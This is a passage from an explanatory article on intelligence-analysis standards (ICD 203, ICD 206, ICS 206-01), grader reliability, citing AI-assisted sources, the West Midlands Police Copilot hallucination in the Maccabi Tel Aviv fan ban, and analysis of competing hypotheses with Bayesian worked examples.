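Under the accuracy standard, analysts should not avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong, and they should be precise about the likelihood, timing and nature of what they expect. The directive points out that clear wording lets someone assess accuracy later.

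### One paragraph, before and after

Suppose a model drafts this paragraph for the border analyst:

> The build-up near the border is consistent with a large, routine exercise. Multiple sources indicate that the activity will end on schedule, and the field hospitals are standard for manoeuvres of this size. We cannot rule out some risk of escalation, but we assess with high confidence that an invasion is unlikely at this time.

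It reads well, and a busy manager might approve it. Here is a version that follows the standards:

> An invasion in the next 30 days is unlikely. We have low confidence in this judgment because we have no reporting on what the country's leaders intend. The defence ministry says the exercise will end on 14 March. A source in one brigade, who has reported reliably before, gave us leave schedules that fit this date. Satellite images from 5 March show four field hospitals. A new source, whose access we have not confirmed, says the hospitals hold blood supplies. We assume that this army takes field hospitals on large exercises. If it does not, the chance of an invasion is roughly even. The exercise may instead be cover for an invasion. The blood supplies fit this explanation better, because stored blood does not keep for long and an exercise needs little of it. Cancelled leave would make an invasion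 more likely, and the departure of the hospitals would make it less likely. On 2 March we judged the chance of an invasion to be roughly even. We have lowered it because we received the leave schedules on 4 March.

The "multiple sources" were a public statement by the ministry and one person's paperwork. "Standard practice" was an assumption, and the judgment changes if it is wrong. The high confidence is gone because the analyst had to give a reason for it and couldn't. A real alternative with evidence behind it replaces the vague risk of escalation, and a 30-day period replaces "at this time", so someone can eventually check the judgment.

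An analyst whose judgment had drifted would find the last two sentences the hardest to write. If no new information had arrived since 2 March, they would have to leave out the explanation, invent one, or admit that their conversation with the model had changed their view.

The new version is also more than three times as long, which matters when the deadline is an hour away.

### What a reviewer needs in hand

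How much a reviewer can catch depends on what they have besides the product:

| What the reviewer has | What they can check | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The product alone | Probability terms, stated confidence, labelled assumptions, alternatives, clarity of argument, relevance, visuals | Whether the evidence is real, accurately described or complete |
| The cited sources and earlier products as well | Source descriptions, whether the reports support the claims, explanations of change | Relevant reports that the product does not cite |
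| The outcome as well | Accuracy | Whether a single correct judgment was sound or lucky |

A few standards fit more than one row. For example, a reviewer can see from the page that an analyst has labelled a statement as evidence, but needs the underlying report to check whether the label is right. Judging relevance also takes some knowledge of who will read the product.

The rewritten paragraph passes every check in the first row but could still be badly wrong. If the leave schedules were from last year's exercise and the model had misread the date, the paragraph would look the same, and only a reviewer who opened the schedules would find the mistake.

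A reviewer who opened the cited sources would not see any reports that the model left out when it searched the folder for the analyst. ICD 203 says that products should acknowledge significant contrary information, but to enforce this, the reviewer would have to search the folder again without relying on the same model.

Even an invasion would not show whether the judgment was bad. Events that analysts correctly call "unlikely" should happen between 20% and 45% of the time, so a fair test of accuracy requires many judgments.

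Riehle, who spent a career in US intelligence, writes in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (2025) that ODNI's evaluators score products against all the tradecraft standards except accuracy, because accuracy is so hard to determine. Rising scores can therefore show that analysts explain their judgments better, but not that those judgments are right more often.

Riehle also describes an early British attempt to grade accuracy. In 1951 the Joint Intelligence Committee commissioned a review of 36 of its assessments of communist intentions. The reviewers counted 25 as proved correct, three as incorrect and eight as "not yet proved incorrect". They admitted that the committee's wording was sometimes equivocal enough to allow a wide margin of error. The count also left out the committee's failure to foresee the Berlin blockade and North Korea's attack on the South, because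 it covered only what the committee had written.

### Do graders agree with each other?

*ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, 2018) tested whether the verdict on a product depends on who reviews it, using a lightly adapted version of the scale that ODNI's evaluators use. Graders mark each standard as poor, fair, good or excellent, worth zero to three points.

The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the reports rather than between the graders. It normally runs from 0 to 1. By the usual convention, values below 0.40 are poor, values from 0.60 to 0.75 are good, and values above 0.75 are excellent.

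In the first experiment, 41 postgraduate students scored 27 reports on invented intelligence problems, with three students scoring each report. They had no training and about half an hour to study the scale, and their agreement was only 0.29. In the second experiment, 36 other students first spent 45 minutes in small groups agreeing on scores for a practice report. Agreement then reached 0.61 on the ten reports that had three graders. The correlation between the students' scores and those of experienced evaluators also rose from 0.29 to 0.61.

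The improvement is encouraging but uncertain. With only ten reports, the margin of error on the second figure extends below zero. Students who had practised together also scored the same report afterwards, so they may have learned each other's habits as much as the scale. After practising, graders agreed more on uncertainty and alternatives, but they still disagreed substantially about the description of sources, the accuracy of judgments and the quality of the logic.

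In a later, larger study, *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues recruited 15 people with advanced training in the humanities and experience of marking essays. After two hours of training, each scored the same 64 reports over four days. The reliability of a single grader was 0.37, which is poor. Averaging scores raised it to 0.50 for two graders, 0.61 for three and 0.90 for all 15.

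Averaging helps because one grader's harshness tends to cancel another's leniency. If a single grader has reliability r, a standard formula predicts the reliability of the average of k graders:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r at 0.366, the formula gives 0.63 for three graders and 0.90 for 15, close to what the researchers measured. They also found that dropping the standard on visuals raised the figure for three graders to 0.76, about as much as doubling the number of graders would have.

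Marcoci and colleagues advise agencies to use at least three graders. ODNI already comes close to this. According to Riehle, two of its evaluators score each product separately and then agree on a result, and a third reviews it.

But averaging can't remove a mistake that all the graders share. If all three mistake tidy, confident prose for good reasoning, they will agree on the wrong score. The 15 graders had a similar worry. One felt that the scale "rewarded just putting headings and separating information", and another described a report that scored highly for its clear message even though it didn't answer the question. Some felt that the scale gave a fair mark to a probability with no explanation but penalised a flawed explanation, which would encourage analysts to explain less. Language models are very good at writing headings and clear messages, so their drafts could plausibly earn higher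 scores than their reasoning deserves.

Both studies left out the standard on explaining change because the invented problems had no earlier analysis to compare with. They therefore don't show whether graders can agree on the standard that matters most for judgment drift. The graders were also not intelligence officers. Real evaluators have more practice, but the material they grade is harder and messier.

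### Do better scores mean better forecasts?

Agreement between graders is of little use if their scores are unrelated to accuracy. In *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*, Manger and van der Weide used the US scale to grade 105 assessments that trainee analysts in the Dutch armed forces wrote between 2018 and 2023. Assessments with successful predictions scored higher than those with failed predictions and those that put the chances at 50-50.

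However, the link between a product's score and the precision of its probabilities was weak. Manger and van der Weide suggest that the large number of 50-50 assessments may have weakened the link, or that the US scale may not suit Dutch products well. Even the clearer result doesn't show that following the standards improves predictions, since able trainees may both write and predict better.

According to the National Intelligence University (2024), which trains US intelligence staff, supporters and many critics of ICD 203 agree that its standards raise "the collective floor, if not the shared ceiling". The evidence so far is consistent with this. Requiring analysts to label assumptions will catch some careless work, but an analyst can comply and still choose the wrong assumption.

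### Britain and the police

Britain's rules cover much the same qualities but place more emphasis on keeping a record. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, or PHIA (2025), sets eight standards for the country's assessment organisations, whose products should be independent, clear, comprehensive, auditable, relevant, rigorous, objective and timely. To make a product auditable, analysts should keep a fully referenced version with notes on the main evidence for each judgment and on any contradictory information that affects it. They should also record the methods they used and the hypotheses they considered. A reviewer should therefore be able to see some of the work that the finished product omits.

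PHIA also wants judgments to be falsifiable, meaning events could prove them wrong. Each should contain a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe. "Unlikely at this time" would fail because it lacks a timeframe.

British analysts use a different probability scale, which PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out. The approximate ranges are:

- remote chance: above 0% to 5%
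- highly unlikely: 10% to 20%
- unlikely: 25% to 35%
- realistic possibility: 40% to just under 50%
- likely or probable: 55% to 75%
- highly likely: 80% to 90%
- almost certain: 95% to just under 100%

The same estimate can therefore be worded differently in the two countries. A 42% chance of invasion is "unlikely" in Washington and a "realistic possibility" in London. The narrower British ranges also make changes in an estimate a little easier to see, because an analyst who went from 44% to 30% would have to change the wording. As in the US, British analysts rate confidence separately. The rating depends on the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is.

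Police and other analysts outside the US agencies have a newer set of rules, the *Intelligence Analysis Standards* (2026) from the International Association of Law Enforcement Intelligence Analysts (IALEIA). It reproduces the nine ICD 203 standards and is firmer than the directive in places. Analysts "shall" list every hypothesis they evaluated as well as the most likely one. They must include information that conflicts with their hypothesis, such as evidence that a suspect is innocent, and other analysts must review the product. The association can only encourage people to follow these rules, but a police analyst may have to defend the work in court, where the defence lawyer has good reason to look for omissions.

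Unlike ICD 203, the IALEIA document covers AI directly. It requires human oversight, a record of the model's limitations and attention to automation bias. Analysts must also be able to trace the data's sources and reproduce the work. Reproducing a chat is difficult because a model may answer the same question differently the next day. At a minimum, the analyst would have to save the question, the reply and the documents supplied, and record the model version.

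## What must a claim that came through a model show about its source?

To check whether a model's answer is right, a reviewer needs the report, photograph or public record behind it. A saved chat shows only what the model wrote. US sourcing rules cover both the original source and the model's involvement. ICD 206 requires a citation wherever a judgment depends on a source and encourages analysts to cite the most original version. ICS 206-01, a newer standard, calls for details of any AI tool that contributed. An analyst who has time to provide only one should cite the original source, because details of the tool explain how a claim arrived but don't let anyone test it.

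### What ICD 206 requires

ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* applies to the types of product that agencies designate. The directive is meant to let readers judge the sources behind an analysis and find them. The current version dates from 22 January 2015 and replaced one from 2007, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives*.

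Analysts show a claim's source mainly through the source reference citation, a numbered endnote. They must write one whenever the text names a source, as in "according to the defence ministry", and whenever a specific part of the analysis, such as a judgment, estimate, alternative hypothesis or confidence level, depends on a source. In the border example, the sentence about blood supplies needs a note, and so does the lowered estimate of the chance of invasion, because it depends on the leave schedules.

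Each note gives the source's originator and date, a page number where there is one, and an identifier that leads to exactly one document. A reader who opens the document should be able to see why it is relevant. If the relevance isn't clear, the analyst has to explain it in the product. A model can easily fail this test by citing a document that is on the right subject but doesn't contain the claim.

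The note should also point to "the most original source that presents the relevant information" in a usable form. If a model's summary draws on a weekly digest, and the digest draws on an embassy cable, the analyst should cite the cable. The wording is "should" rather than "shall", so an analyst in a hurry has some room to cite the digest.

A source descriptor is a short account of how good a source is. It may cover the source's access, motives and possible bias, the age of the information, and the chance that someone planted it. For intelligence reports, analysts must take the descriptor from the original document and must flag and explain any substantial change. That rule has become more useful since 2015 because a language model can drop a caveat when it shortens a descriptor. For example, it might shorten "a new source whose access we have not confirmed" to "a military source". An analyst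 who copies the shorter version makes the source look more reliable without noticing, but a reviewer can catch the change by comparing the copied descriptor with the original.

A source summary statement assesses all the sources together. It should cover their strengths and weaknesses, which of them matter most to the key judgments, and which are "meaningfully corroborative or conflicting". For the border product it might read:

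> Our judgment rests mainly on leave schedules from one source in one brigade. The defence ministry's statement is consistent with them, but the ministry would probably issue the same statement before an invasion. An untested source reported blood supplies at the field hospitals, which conflicts with our judgment.

This is often the most informative paragraph a product could contain, and the directive only "strongly" encourages it.

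Because some sources change or disappear, an agency must keep a record for at least a year when an analyst cites a web posting, a phone call or "a chat session transcript". If the product's judgments hold for a stated period, the agency must keep the record for that period or five years, whichever is shorter. The wording fits a conversation with a model well, though the drafters presumably had chats between people in mind.

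The directive doesn't require analysts to document judgment drift, though. Suppose an analyst spends an afternoon arguing with a model about the border and comes away less worried, without taking any facts from it. No statement in the product depends on the model as a source, so the analyst doesn't have to cite it. The analyst could list the conversation in the "appended" references that ICD 206 allows for background material and analytic techniques, but these are optional.

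The notes also do not show what the analyst left out. The directive tells analysts to avoid exhaustive lists of sources and forbids appending references only to show how widely they searched. That is sensible for a reader with ten minutes, but it also means that the product does not mention the 15 reports a model failed to retrieve.

Agencies can also skip the source notes in a crisis, such as a troop buildup on a border, if they reissue the product with full sourcing within 30 days. The troops may have crossed the border or withdrawn before the sourcing is available.

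### What ICS 206-01 adds for AI

ICD 206 lets ODNI issue extra standards for new kinds of source. ODNI signed one of these, ICS 206-01, on 2 December 2024 to replace a 2017 standard that was not public, as Federal News Network reported. The 2017 version didn't mention AI, according to Pangea Research, whose guide for open-source investigators quotes the new standard at length.

The standard covers publicly available information (such as news articles), information that companies sell (such as satellite images), and the intelligence that analysts produce from either. ODNI, quoted by MeriTalk, justified the update by citing the growth of such data "alongside the increasing utility" of AI. The standard's definition of AI is broad enough to include both programs that recognise tanks in photographs and language models that summarise reports.

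Zubic, in *ICS 206–01*, a checklist for practitioners, sets out what analysts should record about an AI tool:

- its name
- the model version and relevant parameters
- where the training data came from
- how well it performs, for example its precision and recall

Precision is the share of a tool's findings that are correct, and recall is the share of the real cases it finds. Suppose a program labels 10 tents in satellite images as field hospitals and is right about 8 of them. If the images show 16 field hospitals in all, the program's precision is 8/10, or 80%, and its recall is 8/16, or 50%. A reader who knows both figures can tell that the true number of hospitals is probably higher than the number in the product.

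Precision and recall suit programs that sort things into categories, and they need some adapting for a model that writes paragraphs. One way is to treat each citation as a finding. If a model's draft makes ten factual claims and cites a source for eight of them, and six of those citations support their claims, then citation precision is 6/8, or 75%. Recall is 6/10, or 60%, because six of the ten claims have support. A single accuracy score from the model's developer wouldn't show either number.

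Parameters matter because the same model can behave very differently under different instructions. Pangea Research points out that the wording of a prompt can change a model's summary of the same reports, and Naveed and Fain found that instructions also affect how easily a model gives in to its user. A citation that gives only the model's name would hide these differences.

Pangea Research compares an AI tool to a human source, treating the training data as the tool's access, its accuracy rate as its reliability, and its known failures as its limitations. The comparison is helpful for a program that analyses photographs, because the program adds an observation. It is misleading for a language model that summarises a report, because the model has only the report's sentence about, for example, a field hospital that a human source with good access would have seen. Even with a full description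 of the model, the reader can't tell whether the person who wrote that sentence was lying.

Chris Rasmussen, an open-source adviser at ODNI, seems to be describing the first kind of use. In GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*, he says agencies are "consuming more inferences or judgments or scores" from AI, and he wants analysts to cite these outputs and how the tool determined them. He also warns that "you just can't outsource this out to a machine."

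The earlier *Artificial Intelligence Strategies for National Security and Safety Standards* (2019) went further in one respect, recommending that AI products disclose how their makers collected and labelled the data and which data most affected a particular prediction. Identifying the most influential data comes closest to citing an original source, because it could lead readers to something they can examine.

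Under ICS 206-01, if a company resells data from another source, the citation should include who created the data, where it is hosted, and what changes the company made. So an analyst who takes a social media post from a commercial platform that has added a location and a machine translation should name the original author and describe both additions. Analysts should also cite the most stable location they can find. If a source changes rapidly and helped to shape the conclusions, the agency must keep a record of it for a year from the date of the product.

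The standard's title limits it to public, commercial and open-source information. When an agency's own model summarises secret reports, ICD 206 still requires the analyst to cite those reports, but it lists no fields for describing the model.

### When to cite the model and when to cite the original

What a reader needs depends on what the model did. It may have found a document, processed one, or answered from its training.

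| What the model did | What lets a reader test the claim | What details of the model add |
|---|---|---|
| Found a report in a folder | The report | How the search was worded, which may explain what it missed |
| Summarised or translated a report | The report in its original form | A reason to look for lost caveats or mistranslations |
| Counted vehicles in 4,000 images | The images, or a sample that a person has checked | The error rate, without which the count means little |
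| Answered from its training | An independent source that the analyst finds afterwards | A warning that the claim has no source yet |

Details about the model are most useful when nobody can realistically redo its work. No reader will count the vehicles in 4,000 images, so readers need the tool's error rate and a sample to check that rate against. But they can read a two-page report in a few minutes, and then it hardly matters which model led the analyst to it.

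An answer from the model's training is the most dangerous case because it can look complete. Suppose the model writes that the country's army last took field hospitals on an exercise in 2019. The analyst could record the model, version, prompt and date, and comply with every item on Zubic's list, but the exercise might never have happened. Rerunning the prompt wouldn't settle the question, because a model that invented the exercise once may well invent it again, and the second answer would look like confirmation.

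### One report that looks like four

Suppose an untested source tells an officer that the field hospitals hold blood supplies. The officer's report reaches the embassy, which mentions it in a cable. An allied service repeats the cable in its own bulletin, and a newspaper hears the story from the ally. An analyst then asks a model to summarise each of the four documents. Each summary mentions the blood in slightly different words, so the analyst writes that "multiple sources" have reported it, even though all four documents rely on the same untested source.

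Counting copies of one report as independent reports can greatly inflate the probability an analyst gives a claim. Suppose a source has a 60% chance of reporting that the hospitals hold blood if they do, and a 20% chance if they don't. The report is then three times as likely if the claim is true, so it should move an analyst from even odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. Four independent reports would each multiply the odds by three, raising them to 81 to 1, or almost 99%, but four copies of one report still support only 75%.

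Often the analyst can't tell whether a second document is independent. Say there is a 50% chance that it simply copies the first one. The probability of seeing both documents report blood is then:

- if the hospitals hold blood: 0.5 × (0.6 × 0.6) + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.48
- if they don't: 0.5 × (0.2 × 0.2) + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.12

Seeing both documents is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, which justifies a probability of 80%. If the analyst knew that the documents were independent, the probability would be 90%. The second document adds only five points, even though it had a 50% chance of being independent. This is because agreement is more likely from a copy, which always matches its original, than from an independent source. The agreement therefore raises the chance that the second document is a copy, in this example from 50% to 67%.

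Analysts had this problem long before language models, but models probably make it harder to spot. Someone who reads the documents can notice that all four use the same odd phrase, or that the ally's bulletin credits an embassy, but a summary may rewrite the phrase and drop the credit. Models can also create new copies. If three colleagues each ask for a summary of the officer's report and file the results in a shared folder, the next search of that folder will find four documents that all come from one report.

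The rule about the most original source works well here when the analyst can trace the claim to its origin. All four endnotes would then cite the same report, with the same identifier, and the reader would see one source instead of four. The summary statement's question about which sources are "meaningfully corroborative" has the same effect, since the analyst can't answer it without finding out who told whom. If the analyst can't trace the origin, for example because the newspaper won't name its source, the analyst should state that the reports may share an origin and give the second one about as much weight as it gets in the calculation above.

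### Does the note support the sentence?

A citation can fail because the document does not exist, the identifier leads to a different document, the document does not contain the claim, or the document contains only a weaker version of the claim.

Many analytic tools now use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the relevant passages to the model before it writes. This should make invented documents much rarer, because the references come from a real collection, but it doesn't guarantee that a passage supports the sentence that cites it. The intelligence staff of the US Air Force's 55th Wing like how quickly such systems summarise long documents, but in Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* they ask how anyone could verify that the summaries trace back to their sources.

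Even a low error rate adds up over a whole product. If 95% of a model's citations support their claims, and errors occur independently, the chance that all 20 citations in a product do is 0.95^20, or 36%. At 99%, it is 82%. Spot checks offer less protection than they seem to, because a reviewer who opens five of the 20 citations at random will miss a single bad one three times out of four.

A reviewer with limited time would therefore do best to open every note that supports a key judgment. Spot checks across many products are still useful for estimating how often a tool gets citations wrong on the agency's own documents, which is the performance figure readers need, but the sample has to be fairly large. If a reviewer checks 100 citations and finds no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be 3%, and at that rate nearly half of all products with 20 citations would contain at least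 one error.

### The match that never took place

On 6 November 2025 the Birmingham football club Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv with no visiting supporters. The city's safety advisory group, which advises the council on public safety at events, had recommended that the Israeli club receive no tickets. The ban caused an international row, and the Home Secretary asked the police inspectorate to examine the intelligence behind it. The chief inspector, Andy Cooke, reported preliminary findings on 14 January 2026 after reviewing about 200 documents and carrying out 20 interviews.

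West Midlands Police first planned for the visiting fans to attend. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, traces the change of plan to an online meeting on 1 October 2025 and to official Dutch reports that the force read afterwards. At the meeting, Dutch commanders described the disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. Nobody recorded the meeting, and the West Midlands officer who attended told inspectors that he took handwritten notes, turned them into an email and then disposed of the notes. The surviving documents and people's memories conflict, so the inspectors could not establish what the Dutch police had said.

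The order of events over the next few weeks matters:

- **7 October:** the silver commander, who ran the operational planning, briefed the advisory group orally. Cooke found the briefing materially accurate.
- **9 October:** the group's chair asked the force for a "slightly more clear rationale".
- **10 October:** the gold commander, who set the overall strategy, replied with a letter that contained several inaccurate statements about Amsterdam.
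- **16 October:** officers gave a second oral briefing, which did not repeat those statements. The group advised Aston Villa to give the visiting club no tickets.
- **24 October:** after public criticism, the group met again to reconsider. The silver commander supplied a written report, which repeated inaccuracies from the letter and added more.

The written report included a match that never took place, between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham United in London on 9 November 2023. A member of the force told the inspectors that the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination".

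Parliament took more than a month to get the same answer. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the chief constable told MPs on 1 December that the error came from "social media scraping". On 6 January he said that the force did not use AI and that someone had found the match through Google. He then wrote to correct this. The committee concluded that he had not intentionally misled it, since nobody had told him about Copilot, but it criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". It also saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised.

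The group gave its advice on 16 October, eight days before it considered the report with the invented match, so the dates don't support the common claim that an AI hallucination got football fans banned. Cooke's letter also lists eight inaccuracies in the report and attributes only one of them to AI.

The committee's evidence complicates this second point. It saw confidential material indicating that some of the force's main claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query, and it understood that some of the information in the letter of 10 October, which preceded the advice, came from an AI search. Cooke adds that the second oral briefing left out the inaccuracies, but that they would still have been in the commanders' minds when they made their recommendation. So Copilot may have contributed to the ban through its claims about Amsterdam, though not through the West Ham match.

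The risk of disorder was also real. The committee accepts that the force had high-confidence intelligence about local tension, including a call among some people in Birmingham to "arm themselves". Neither Cooke nor the committee found evidence that antisemitism motivated the recommendation.

Prinsley (2026), in *West Midlands Police scandal must not be repeated, warn Jewish leaders*, reported in August that the police watchdog had announced an investigation into conduct around the ban. The watchdog is examining possible gross misconduct by the former chief constable and three other officers and staff, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). It had not reached a finding by late 2026.

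The inspectorate published its final report on 4 September. According to Police Professional, the inspectorate called for new national guidance on AI in police intelligence work and for chief constables to put robust checks on any product made with AI's help. It also recommended that members of safety advisory groups declare when they have used AI, and that a person always verify the output.

### Which rule would have caught which error?

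US sourcing rules are a useful test of the written report, although they don't apply to British police. The table goes through Cooke's eight inaccuracies in order.

| Claim in the report | What the inspectors found | Sourcing rule that would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Maccabi's last match in Britain was against West Ham in 2023 | The match never took place | Cite the most original source: no match record exists |
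| 5,000 Dutch officers deployed in Amsterdam | Dutch police gave the inspectors a figure of 1,200 | Keep a record of the meeting |
| More than 200 visiting fans had links to the Israeli military | The force had merged several sources and stated the result as fact | Cite and describe each source separately |
| 500–600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential areas | Cite the Dutch account |
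| They tore down Palestinian flags | Official reports recorded three incidents involving flags | Cite the official report |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentioned an assault on one driver | Cite the official report |
| They threw members of the public into the river | Someone threw a Maccabi fan into a canal, apparently from a pro-Palestinian group | Cite the official report |
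| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing | Cite the official report |

The last four errors are the most revealing, because the force had reviewed the official Dutch reports, which contained better information. An officer who had to give a page number for the claim about the river would have looked for the page and found that the person in the water was a Maccabi supporter. This check requires no knowledge of AI and works equally well whether the false claim came from Copilot, a colleague or a bad memory.

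The number of Dutch police shows how a claim can grow when nobody ties it to a record. The force's records of the Dutch briefing and the letter of 10 October both gave a figure of about 2,000 officers. Two weeks later the figure was 5,000. The Dutch commanders told inspectors that they had used that number for a different match, played by the Israeli national team in Paris. The committee reports that the chief constable later described the figure as a "professional assumption". ICD 206's rule on temporary sources would have required the force to keep a record of the meeting for at least a year. The rule doesn't require the original handwritten notes, so the email might have satisfied it, though a recording would have been far better.

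Citing Microsoft Copilot beside the West Ham match might have prompted someone on the advisory group to look the match up, though the citation alone would not have shown that it was fictional. It would also have shown the chief constable where the claim came from before he appeared in front of MPs. But the officer who used Copilot apparently had no authorisation, and someone who uses a forbidden tool has a reason not to cite it. West Midlands Police has since barred AI from similar intelligence work, which may reduce errors but could also make any remaining use harder to see. The inspectorate's approach of declaring AI use and verifying the results avoids this problem, provided that people do declare it.

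Citations could not have prevented some of what went wrong. Cooke found that not all the material in the report had passed through the force's intelligence unit, and that the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report. As a result, the force didn't properly validate what it relied on. Endnotes would have helped the unit check the report faster, but only if someone had sent it the report. The advisory group could have checked the endnotes instead, but the committee found that it didn't sufficiently challenge the police even though events in Amsterdam were a matter of public record.

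Cooke also concluded that confirmation bias about the Maccabi fans had affected both what the force told the group and how strongly it argued its case. The listed errors fit this conclusion, because careless mistakes should fall on both sides, and all of these except the West Ham match made the disorder in Amsterdam sound worse or the visiting fans sound more to blame. But Cooke chose which errors to list, so the pattern suggests bias without proving it.

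Better citations would have corrected those statements but not the flawed search for evidence. The force asked only the Dutch police about Maccabi's supporters, although the club had played elsewhere in Europe more recently. It consulted representatives of the local Jewish community only after recommending the ban. It told the advisory group much more about the danger from the visiting fans than about the danger to them. Officers could have cited this material accurately in every endnote and still written a one-sided report. A source summary statement, which covers weaknesses and conflicts in the sources, might have exposed the imbalance, but the officers writing it had already made up their minds.

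## How does the analysis of competing hypotheses work?

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is a written procedure for testing several explanations against the same evidence. The analyst marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation, then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. This makes it harder to gather evidence only for a preferred explanation, a problem that accurate endnotes can't prevent. But counting the evidence against each explanation doesn't account for how likely each one was to begin with, and in a simple example the count ranks three explanations in the opposite order from Bayes' rule.

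Richards Heuer of the CIA developed the method for analysts working on particularly difficult problems. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles written for internal CIA use between 1978 and 1986, which applied psychologists' findings about reasoning from incomplete information. Niemoczynski (2025) writes in *Applying Epistemology to Analysis*, an article in the CIA's own journal, that the work "remains widely influential".

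ACH is one of several structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step written procedures for exposing an analyst's reasoning and reducing bias. Another is the key assumptions check, in which analysts question what they take for granted. In devil's advocacy, they build the best possible case against a strongly held view. *A Tradecraft Primer*, a US government guide, classifies devil's advocacy as a contrarian technique.

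### The eight steps

Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out the procedure:

1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who see the problem differently.
2. List the important evidence and arguments for and against each one.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence, and mark how each item bears on each hypothesis.
4. Reword, add or merge hypotheses, and remove evidence that doesn't help to tell them apart.
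5. Reach a tentative view of how likely each hypothesis is, mainly by trying to disprove them.
6. Find the few items that the conclusion depends on, and ask what would change if they were wrong.
7. Report the likelihood of every hypothesis, including the less likely ones.
8. Name future developments that would show that events are taking a different course.

When choosing hypotheses, the analyst should drop those that evidence contradicts but keep those that merely lack evidence. Heuer's example is India's 1998 nuclear tests. US agencies had reported beforehand that they saw no indication India would test soon. But a government planning a surprise test would hide its preparations, so the lack of visible signs was weak evidence that no test was coming. Heuer argues that ACH would have led analysts to list a concealed test as a hypothesis and ask whether they could expect to detect the preparations.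 He has the benefit of hindsight, but the question is useful whenever an analyst writes, or a model generates, a claim that there is "no evidence" of something.

Evidence in the second step includes the analyst's assumptions and expected events that have not happened. An army about to invade would presumably bring up ammunition, so a lack of ammunition should have its own row. A summary of the available reports can easily omit it, because people rarely report that something did not happen.

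The analyst fills in the matrix one row at a time, comparing each item with all the hypotheses. The usual marks are C for consistent, I for inconsistent and N/A for not applicable. *Before the Action* (2026), a test of how well language models generate hypotheses, uses much the same notation. The analyst waits until the fifth step to read down the columns and judge each hypothesis as a whole.

The last step, in which analysts list the developments that would change their minds, does the most to protect against judgment drift. Heuer points out that specifying these developments in advance makes them harder to explain away. If the analyst also gives the list to a reviewer before consulting a model, the list becomes an external commitment.

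### Why evidence against a hypothesis counts for more

Evidence is diagnostic if it is much more probable under one hypothesis than under another. In Heuer's medical example, a high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill but doesn't help much in deciding which illness. Similarly, tents and field kitchens near a border don't help much in telling an exercise from an invasion, because an army needs them for both. An analyst could list 50 such items under "exercise" and feel very sure, and a language model could easily add 50 more, but the longer list would still do little to rule out an invasion.

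The chapter includes an invented matrix on whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. Saddam Hussein's public promise not to retaliate is consistent with every hypothesis, because he might retaliate anyway. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are diagnostic, because they are more likely if Iraq is planning to retaliate.

Heuer therefore ranks hypotheses by how few inconsistent items they have. Supporting evidence can't prove a hypothesis if it fits the others equally well, but one contrary item may be enough to reject a hypothesis. That last claim is fully right only if the item would be nearly impossible under the hypothesis. If three exercises in ten include field hospitals, the arrival of field hospitals makes an exercise less likely but is far from ruling it out.

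### Three explanations for troops on a border

Suppose troops gather on a border. The analyst's three hypotheses are an exercise, a coercive signal (a threat meant to win concessions without a fight) and an invasion. Of the last 20 build-ups on this border, 14 were exercises, five were coercive signals and one led to an invasion. The analyst uses these shares as prior probabilities, meaning the probability of each hypothesis before the new evidence. Two reports then arrive, one that field hospitals have moved up to the border and the other that the army has cancelled leave.

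Heuer doesn't say how improbable an item must be under a hypothesis to count as inconsistent with it. In this table, the analyst marks an item "I" if its probability under the hypothesis is below 0.5.

| | Exercise | Coercive signal | Invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Field hospitals move up | 0.3 (I) | 0.4 (I) | 0.9 (C) |
| Army cancels leave | 0.4 (I) | 0.5 (C) | 0.9 (C) |
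| Inconsistent items | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Rank under ACH | Third | Second | First |
| Probability under Bayes' rule | 48% | 29% | 23% |

The last row can be derived from 10,000 hypothetical build-ups like this one. About 7,000 are exercises, and if the two items are independent, both appear in 7,000 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 840, of them. Both also appear in 500 of the 2,500 coercive signals and 405 of the 500 invasions. That makes 1,745 build-ups with both items, of which 840, or 48%, are exercises.

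In ICD 203's terms, an exercise has a "roughly even chance" and an invasion is "unlikely". An analyst who took the ACH ranking at face value would tell policymakers that an invasion was the most likely explanation. The new evidence does favour an invasion, as the matrix shows, and raises its probability from 5% to 23%. That rise may well justify a warning, but an exercise is still more probable.

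The matrix doesn't produce a probability, so the analyst still has to choose between "unlikely" and "likely" by judgment, and may ask a model to help.

### What the count leaves out

Bayes' rule can also work by counting evidence against each hypothesis, which makes its differences from ACH easier to see. A hypothesis gets one penalty point for each halving of probability, so a probability of 0.5 adds one point and 0.25 adds two. In general, a probability p adds −log₂(p) points. The hypothesis with the fewest points is the most probable.

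| Penalty points | Exercise | Coercive signal | Invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.51 | 2.00 | 4.32 |
| Field hospitals | 1.74 | 1.32 | 0.15 |
| Cancelled leave | 1.32 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
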